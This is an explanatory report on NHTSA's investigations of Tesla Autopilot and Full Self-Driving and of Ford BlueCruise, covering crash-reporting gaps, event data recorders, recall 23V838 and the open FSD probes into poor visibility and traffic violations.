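### How NHTSA could find the missing crashes

The order gives manufacturers a reason not to collect crash information, and they break no rule by not collecting it. A company that builds a good crash-detection system will file more reports, look worse in the public data and give investigators more to ask about.

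In its comments on the order, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed closing this loophole by changing the definition of notice, so that a manufacturer technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance would have a duty to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition already covers information from any source, not only telematics. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the definition covers only information a manufacturer has received, and Consumer Reports was concerned about information that manufacturers could receive but don't.

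The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to equip new Level 2 cars with telematics that alert the manufacturers to reportable crashes. This would put companies on a more equal footing, and much of the technology already exists. Sixteen carmakers offered free automatic crash notification on at least some of their 2024 models, usually for five years. But the requirement would apply only to new cars, so the reporting gap would persist for years while older cars remained on the road.

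### Tesla's late reports

Even a company with good telematics can report crashes late. When NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla in August 2025, it wrote that the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of those reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

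NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists about 120 of the company's reports, equivalent to roughly 5% of all the incidents Tesla had reported by the end of the year. For each one, NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash and why the report came so much later. The date of notice is crucial because the reporting deadline runs from it. If a car's message never reached Tesla, the company may not have broken the deadline, but if the message sat unread in a database, NHTSA could argue that the reporting period had already begun.

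The agency also requested a history of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. Early information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars had blocked crash data. Tesla had listed "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some reports, and NHTSA wanted to know what Tesla employees had done to find those crashes.

Some crashes may have gone unreported. In the September letter, NHTSA wrote that it had received allegations of unreported crashes among customers' claims involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and told Tesla to list any. NHTSA dropped that demand from a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 10 October. Instead, it asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data don't support, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. The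 order covers unverified allegations, so Tesla can't justify leaving out a crash merely because its telematics don't confirm the customer's account.

Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome, but audit queries can take years.

### What the public can't see

Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to treat three parts of a report as confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. In the written account, the manufacturer has to bracket the passages it wants to withhold. NHTSA still receives the full report, but the public sees a redaction notice in place of the withheld text, at least until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

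Outsiders can still see the model, the month and what the car hit when a company withholds the system's version, whether the driver was using it where the manufacturer intended, and how the crash unfolded. A researcher would need those withheld details to distinguish a failure of the system from misuse by the driver.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that companies should "rarely, if ever" be able to withhold the facts of a crash on a public road. NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims. Secrecy seems hardest to justify for the version name, which manufacturers often publicise themselves. A written account of a crash could plausibly reveal how a car's sensors classify objects, but that would justify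 removing only a sentence or two.

### What the car records

NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that manufacturers failed to report. But the police often can't tell whether a Level 2 system was on, because the car's standard crash recorder doesn't have to store that information.

An event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. Federal rules don't require cars to have one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 model-year passenger vehicles do. Any recorder a manufacturer installs must meet federal regulation Part 563. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording time from five seconds to 20 and raised the frequency from two readings a second to ten.

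The amendment did not add data about driving automation or automatic emergency braking. An investigator may see a car's speed at every tenth of a second without knowing whether the driver or the software was controlling it. Even if manufacturers added Level 2 data to the recorder, a 20-second recording would not cover the order's full 30-second window.

In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB got most of its information about the system from other equipment that Ford had chosen to install, but the data were incomplete. The main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash, and investigators could not determine why. Ford's telematics data did not cover the last five and a half minutes of that journey. In the Philadelphia crash, the module saved only two seconds of data from before the impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special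 tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. According to the NTSB, without Ford's help neither its own investigators nor the local police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

In 2017, the NTSB recommended that the Department of Transportation define what data cars should record about automated control and that NHTSA apply that definition to new vehicles. NHTSA's autumn 2024 regulatory agenda included a plan to seek public comment on adding data about partial automation to Part 563, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025. In 2026, the NTSB called the inaction "alarming" and recommended that new Level 2 cars record whether the system was available, when it was engaged or would not engage, what alerts the driver received, and any faults in the system or in related functions such as emergency braking.

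The European Union has required much of this in new passenger models since July 2022 and in all new passenger vehicles since July 2024. According to the NTSB, recorders there must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a triggering event. The rules don't name partial automation, but they cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the recorder should show whether both were on. Manufacturers that sell the same models in Europe and the United States would therefore have little reason to call a similar U.S. requirement technically impractical.

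## What did the Autopilot investigation find, and did the recall fix the problem?

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The day was clear and the road was dry. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the NHTSA report that closed the agency's first Autopilot investigation, estimates that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds. The driver didn't brake or steer, and the car's automatic emergency braking didn't respond. The driver's last recorded action was raising the set speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the impact.

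NHTSA closed that investigation without finding a defect. Almost seven years later, after the agency had reviewed hundreds more crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars over how Autopilot monitored drivers. NHTSA then began to doubt that the recall had worked.

### The first investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 June 2016. The investigation covered an estimated 25,000 Model S cars at first, according to its opening notice, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2016), and 43,781 Model S and Model X vehicles by the end.

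Investigators found that the Tesla's emergency braking had worked as designed, and that its limits were normal at the time. The car braked only if its radar and camera both detected an imminent crash, and the camera's software was trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rears, which the side of a trailer didn't match. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 both avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic.

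The driver's inattention was a harder problem. If Autopilot went long enough without detecting hands on the wheel or any other sign of attention, it displayed a visual alert. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder chime 10 seconds after that, then began slowing the car after another five seconds. At 74 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in those 30 seconds. In September 2016, Tesla changed the timing and added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver didn't respond adequately.

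NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or use Autopilot in unsuitable places. The agency called distraction lasting more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", but concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk. It closed the case in January 2017, adding that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

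The evidence for that conclusion was thin. NHTSA had established that Tesla thought about misuse and tested its solutions, but it offered little evidence that they kept drivers watching the road. It also accepted that drivers could switch Autopilot on anywhere, although the manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. In the agency's defence, most of the crashes it reviewed had developed within three or four seconds, so the Williston crash looked like an exception.

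In its closing report, NHTSA also stated that the rate of crashes per mile in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. The agency had compared all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so the figure couldn't show how safe the cars were while drivers used Autopilot. The statistical firm Quality Control Systems Corp. later disputed the reported drop in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

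### What the NTSB concluded about four Tesla crashes

The NTSB also investigated the Williston crash and was more critical of the car's design. In its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

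The board reached similar conclusions about three later crashes:

- In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Model S hit a fire engine parked on a freeway at the scene of an earlier crash. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance, together with a design that permitted both.
- In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier beside an exit, and the driver died. The NTSB cited the system's limitations and the driver's distraction, probably by a phone game. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had contributed.
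- In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Model 3 hit a truck crossing its path, and the driver died. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance. It also faulted Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for having no way to check that manufacturers did so.

The Delray Beach crash was the most awkward of the three for NHTSA because it closely resembled an earlier crash that the agency had investigated and decided not to pursue.

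### Why parked emergency vehicles started the second investigation

In August 2021, NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE21020, after eleven crashes in which Teslas reportedly using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. The earliest was the Culver City crash. These crashes were hard to explain away because a parked fire engine with its lights flashing is highly conspicuous. NHTSA later dropped one of the eleven, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic and unlit, and added six others, some involving road-maintenance trucks.

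NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines sixteen crashes. All happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended Autopilot to be used, so the company couldn't blame drivers for using it in the wrong place. Where video existed, the scene ahead was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. The cars gave collision warnings in most cases, and emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact.

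Eleven of the crashes had more detailed data. No driver in that group took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars had issued no alert about the driver's attention until the final minute, and four had issued none at all since Autopilot last came on.

This is some of the strongest evidence in the investigation. Tesla usually argued that drivers had ignored its instructions, but its monitoring system registered these drivers as complying. A hand resting on the wheel met the system's requirement whether or not the driver was looking at the road.

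The pattern extended beyond crashes with emergency vehicles. Investigators closely examined 191 other crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or inconclusive evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be driving where the manual warned of limitations, such as in rain, on ice or on ordinary roads. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

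NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022, citing foreseeable misuse among its reasons, and expanded it to an estimated 830,000 vehicles. In August it asked Tesla for the evidence it used to decide how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, according to Insurance Journal (2022). NHTSA had asked a similar question in 2016, but this time it also had crash data to compare with the answer.

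### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

By the end of August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, describes three patterns covering 467 of them. A companion paper, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), accounts for the rest.

| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
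|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: car was using Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
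| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded more than half of the fatal crashes, so it did not blame Autopilot for every death. The quality of the evidence varied. Investigators assessed 446 crashes up to August 2022 in detail, using sources such as onboard video, data logs and event data recorders. For the other 510, reported under the Standing General Order, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

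All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA attributed to the three patterns were frontal, and 14 people died in them. In one crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a turning truck. In another frontal crash in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided the truck, and could have avoided hitting the child or reduced the harm.

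For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to see the danger. Investigators had data on drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

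These percentages show that inattentive drivers could keep using Autopilot until they hit something plainly visible. They don't show how attentive Autopilot's users are in general. Drivers who noticed a stopped truck and braked in time had no crash for NHTSA to review, so a sample like this will always overrepresent inattentive drivers. The percentages also don't show that the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

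The 111 crashes involving cancelled steering had a different mechanism. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but Traffic-Aware Cruise Control kept the car at speed. A driver who had nudged the wheel by accident might not realise that nobody was steering, which engineers call mode confusion. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the override. It had also looked at mode confusion in 2017, but found only isolated incidents.

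Drivers had even less time to react on slippery roads, because a car that lost grip generally left its lane almost immediately. Paying closer attention might not have saved many of these drivers. The more promising safeguard would have been to slow the car or refuse to engage Autopilot when the road was too wet.

### Why NHTSA blamed the design

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident because it was easy to switch on and took substantial control of the car, but that its monitoring was too weak to ensure they still supervised it. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

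NHTSA had requested data from twelve other manufacturers in 2021, and it judged Tesla an "industry outlier". One difference was that Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to make a small steering correction, then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane centring by themselves. Tesla drivers therefore had a reason not to help with the steering. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

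NHTSA didn't show that Teslas on Autopilot crashed more often per mile than other cars. It said it couldn't know the true rate because Tesla's telematics largely captured crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. Investigators relied instead on what happened in each crash, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did.

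This evidence was enough for NHTSA to pursue a defect. But Tesla could have argued in court that people also hit parked vehicles when driving without Autopilot, and that NHTSA couldn't say how many of these crashes Autopilot had caused without a crash rate. A judge would have had to decide how much weight to give those arguments.

The crashes were much like the one in Williston, where a driver also failed to react to a visible truck while the car performed as designed. By 2023 there had been too many to plausibly treat them as exceptions. In 2017 NHTSA had given Tesla credit for considering misuse and adding safeguards, but in the later investigation it judged the safeguards by whether they worked.

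### What Tesla agreed to change

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided to issue a recall on 5 December and filed it a week later as recall 23V838. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles built since October 2012, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect.

Tesla conceded in its report to NHTSA that the controls might not prevent misuse. The danger it described was that a driver might fail to supervise Autosteer, fail to notice that it was off, or use it where it worked less well. Tesla left the entry for the cause of the defect blank.

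Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve NHTSA's investigation, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis." It also repeated that the driver is responsible for the car and must keep hands on the wheel at all times. Settling spared both sides a court case, but a company that doubts there is a defect has less reason to do more than the minimum to fix it.

The fix was a wireless software update, and a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes its five parts:

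| Problem | What Tesla changed | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers not realising that Autosteer is off | Added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can switch it off again |
| Use away from highways | Applied stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still use Autopilot on these roads |
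| Drivers disengaging as soon as Autopilot comes on | Increased monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and timing of the checks |
| Drivers disengaging later | Added a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Works only if the car detects the inattention |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

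The single-pull option is a sensible answer to mode confusion because drivers can feel the car lose speed without looking at the screen. It makes little sense to leave the option off by default, since the drivers most likely to need it don't know they are at risk.

None of the five changes directly addressed loss of grip, although slippery roads accounted for 31% of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's three patterns. Tesla released an update outside the recall to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose contact with a wet road. It also released a separate update for high-speed crashes in lanes where drivers have to turn.

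### Why NHTSA questioned the recall

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the remedy worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal, six involved slippery roads and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three patterns had continued. NHTSA's opening document recorded no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

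The 20 crashes prove that the remedy hadn't eliminated the problem, but we can't tell much from them about whether, or how much, it helped. In roughly the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is fewer than five a month, at face value a large improvement. But the count was preliminary, many cars received the update only partway through the period, and crash reports can arrive months late.

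Tests at the agency's vehicle research centre raised further concern. Testers covered the cabin camera in cars with the old and new software and found no difference in when the attention warnings began. With the camera covered, the system monitors attention largely through the steering wheel, and drivers had satisfied that check before many of the earlier crashes. The result suggests that the recall did little to make the wheel-based warnings come sooner, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in cars whose cameras had a clear view.

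The testers also found that a driver could turn the single-pull option on or off while the car was moving. The two updates that Tesla had left out of the recall, for hydroplaning and turn lanes, concerned problems that NHTSA had already raised with the company.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, was harsher. He thought the letter showed that the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the regulator, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The opt-in setting and Tesla's statement that it disagreed with NHTSA lend some support to the claim that Tesla was trying to pacify the regulator. But a count of 20 crashes and a test with a covered camera are not enough to establish that the recall did little.

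### Installing the update and curing the defect

Almost every recalled car now has the new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 vehicles as remedied by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 of 2,031,220, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. Wireless updates make such a high rate possible because owners don't have to visit a dealer.

A figure like this would be nearly enough to show that a conventional recall had fixed the problem, because replacing a cracked wheel, for example, removes the defect. Autopilot's defect lay in how drivers behaved when they used it, and installing software doesn't guarantee that they behave differently. A driver whose car has the update can still leave the single-pull option off, rest a hand on the wheel and look at a phone.

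NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the update to find out whether the recall fixed the defect. It asked Tesla for that mileage by week, the number of warnings and suspensions, and the number of cars with the single-pull option switched on. It also asked whether Tesla had estimated what percentage of crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people. Results from such tests would be especially useful because engineers can check that a warning appears on time without learning whether it makes drivers look up.

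Even with these numbers, the comparison would be difficult because Tesla distributed the update over several months, and cars that received it early may have differed from those that received it late. Some owners were also trying Full Self-Driving, which would reduce their time on Autopilot and perhaps change which drivers still used it. NHTSA also asked for data on those trials.

Tesla's answers are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company sent its first response on 1 July 2024 and requested confidentiality for all of it. In August, after Tesla reported technical difficulties, NHTSA (2024) gave it until 4 September to submit attachments on the updates the company had left out of the recall.

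As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of its query, which it opened more than two and a half years earlier with a 120-day target. The delay matters more for the roughly two million older cars the recall covered than for new cars, which no longer come with Autopilot. If the remedy is inadequate, drivers of the recalled cars have been relying on it since the winter of 2023–24.

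### The unexpected-braking investigation

NHTSA closed another investigation of Tesla's driver assistance without a recall. It concerned "phantom braking", in which a car on cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving suddenly slows for no apparent reason. NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation in February 2022, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y vehicles from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and closed it on 29 June 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

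NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document closing the investigation, reports 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, mostly from Tesla's own records. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

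Fewer than 500 crashes fit Autopilot's three patterns, about one for every 55 reports of phantom braking. The difference in outcome is mostly due to the difference in harm, but also to the driver's ability to respond. A driver notices sudden braking at once and can press the accelerator, as most of those who complained did. When Autopilot fails to brake for a parked fire engine, an inattentive driver notices nothing unusual until it is too late.

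Drivers also reported the braking less often, which may mean it became less common. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Earlier complaints had risen around the time of news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so publicity probably explains some of the rise and fall. NHTSA again wrote that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

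NHTSA found no crashes among thousands of reports of moderate needless braking, which is also relevant to Ford's argument that needless hard braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford was worried about harder braking than most Tesla drivers described, and some rear-end collisions may have gone unreported. Even so, a manufacturer that cites needless braking as a reason to let a car drive into a stopped vehicle should be able to say how often such braking would cause a crash.

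## What is under investigation in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)?

Autopilot typically failed by holding its lane and speed until the car hit something the driver should have seen. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does much more of the driving. It follows a route on city streets and highways, responds to traffic signals, chooses lanes and turns at junctions. The driver must still supervise it at all times, so it remains a Level 2 system. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have two defect investigations of FSD open, one into crashes in glare, fog and dust and the other into traffic violations by cars using it. The agency has also been examining a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla killed a woman inside her home.

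### Why its faults are different

With Autopilot on, a driver watching the road often had several seconds to notice that the car wasn't reacting to a hazard. FSD can create the hazard itself, and the driver can't start reacting until the car makes the mistake.

If a Tesla stopped at a red light pulls away gently while the light is still red, it covers 20 feet in about two and a half seconds, which at many junctions is enough to put it in the path of crossing traffic. A driver with a foot near the brake can stop it in time, but one who spends a second wondering whether the light has changed probably can't. If the car steers into an oncoming lane, the driver may have even less time, because the Tesla and the oncoming vehicle are already moving and the Tesla only has to travel a few feet sideways.

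The driver also has to guess what the car is about to do. On a highway, the car should nearly always carry on, so a deviation is easy to notice. At a junction, a car edging forward for a better view looks at first like one about to run the light.

### The 2023 recall

Problems at junctions date back to at least February 2023, when Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the system, then called Full Self-Driving Beta. The cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without fully stopping, or enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution. They could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a wireless update, as it did ten months later when it recalled Autopilot.

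NHTSA's current investigation includes new reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes. The reports suggest that a fault can return after a recall when the manufacturer keeps replacing the software. They don't prove that the old remedy failed, because Tesla has rewritten much of the software since 2023.

### Whether the cameras can recognise a bad view

FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that should recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024, after companies' crash reports revealed four crashes in reduced visibility.

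NHTSA's evaluation took 17 months, more than four times the agency's target. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the evaluation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

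On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In the opening notice, it raised the estimated population to 3,203,754 vehicles and listed six more recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA counts every Tesla in the United States that has ever had the system activated, so the population is larger than the number of people using FSD.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until 27 June 2024. The company began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

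According to Tesla's own analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

### What would count as a defect

NHTSA has defined this alleged defect more narrowly than the one in Ford's BlueCruise, which is a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash. It alleges that Tesla's detection system fails to recognise a degraded view and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla designed the software to do both, so NHTSA may find it easier to prove a failure.

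Tesla can argue that an attentive driver sees the fog too. The company has repeatedly told regulators and courts that it warns drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. The argument is reasonable for thick fog but weaker for glare or dust, because a driver who can see well enough to drive has no way of knowing that the camera can't. NHTSA wrote in its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions were inhibiting FSD, or that they needed to step in.

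The timing of the warning therefore matters. A driver travelling at 70 mph who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs nearly 400 feet to stop. At 70 mph, the car covers that distance in just under four seconds. If the warning comes later than that, braking can reduce the force of a collision with a stopped vehicle but can't prevent it.

NHTSA asked Tesla to state separately how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency excluded ordinary rain and darkness from its definition of reduced visibility because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

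### The trade-off behind the warnings

Several of the letter's 24 requests concern how readily the software warns drivers. The software appears to estimate the probability that something has degraded the cameras' view, and to respond when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

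NHTSA asked Tesla for the thresholds, counts of correct, false and missed detections, and the number of training images showing fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it had observed. Ford faced a similar trade-off when it limited the Mach-E's response to stationary vehicles.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is properly watching the road may not notice a silent message on a screen, and this is the driver it is most important to alert. Fewer alarming messages might make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously, but the change looks hard to defend without good test results. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

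The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", including emails, meeting notes and test records. It considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The contents aren't public, and the title alone doesn't show that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was unsafe.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Better processing could plausibly help a camera facing a low sun, because the sensor still receives useful light from the road. It would probably help less in dense fog or dust, which stops much of that light from reaching the lens. NHTSA asked which cars and software versions have the feature, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

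In the letter, NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether these statements match what the system can do. If Tesla's engineers answer that a statement is inaccurate, NHTSA will have evidence that the company gave drivers the wrong expectations.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer some questions, including the one about needless braking. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since then. Its one-year target for an engineering analysis runs until March 2027.

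A recall might be harder to design than the one for Autopilot. Tesla could add an earlier or louder warning through a wireless update, but that would only help if the software can recognise when the cameras can't see well. If it can't do so reliably, Tesla might have to restrict where and when FSD operates, or add sensors to some cars.

### Red lights, wrong-way driving and railway crossings

The traffic-law investigation began on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reports. Those include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports describe three kinds of behaviour:

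| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Reports under the Standing General Order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing double yellow lines or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

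Some reports allege more than one of these failures, so the rows overlap. The quality of the evidence varies. A complaint may be one owner's recollection of a frightening moment. The six red-light reports from Tesla describe collisions with other vehicles in the junction, and four of the collisions injured people. In at least some of the red-light reports, the car appeared to stop completely, then move off while the light was still red.

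Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. If it is, investigators can test it. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at that junction, but a correction for one location wouldn't necessarily help at others with a similar layout.

NHTSA focused on whether the system's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". Some drivers reported that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, and some lane changes into oncoming traffic apparently left little time to intervene. Tesla can't blame inattention if an attentive driver could not have reacted in time. That defense is stronger when a car creeps away from a red light, because an alert driver can often stop it.

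The investigation also covers railway crossings, although the opening document gives no count of crossing incidents. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that in September 2025 Senator Richard Blumenthal and others had urged NHTSA to investigate, citing a growing number of near-collisions. Crossings leave little margin for error because a train cannot swerve or stop quickly.

### Tesla's answers and the latest counts

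NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, counts 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. Some news coverage, including the report that FIPA republished, compared the 62 complaints with the 58 reports in October. Only 44 of those 58 were complaints, so the number of complaints rose by 18 rather than four. News of the investigation may have prompted some owners to complain.

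NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation and showing what the car detected, what it planned to do, what it displayed to the driver and how the driver responded. Investigators can then tell whether a car that ran a red light mistook it for green, which is a perception problem, or identified it correctly and went anyway, which is a planning problem. NHTSA also asked specifically about a third possibility, that the car followed a map that conflicted with its cameras.

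For each crash, Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. Tesla has an interest in answering yes, so the timelines will probably be more informative than its opinion. The agency also requested the monthly mileage driven with FSD engaged.

Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reproduces Tesla's request for more time, in which the company explained that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla said the search had returned many unrelated items, so 8,313 is not a count of traffic violations. Tesla also complained that it had to answer three large information requests at once, one of them about its late crash reports.

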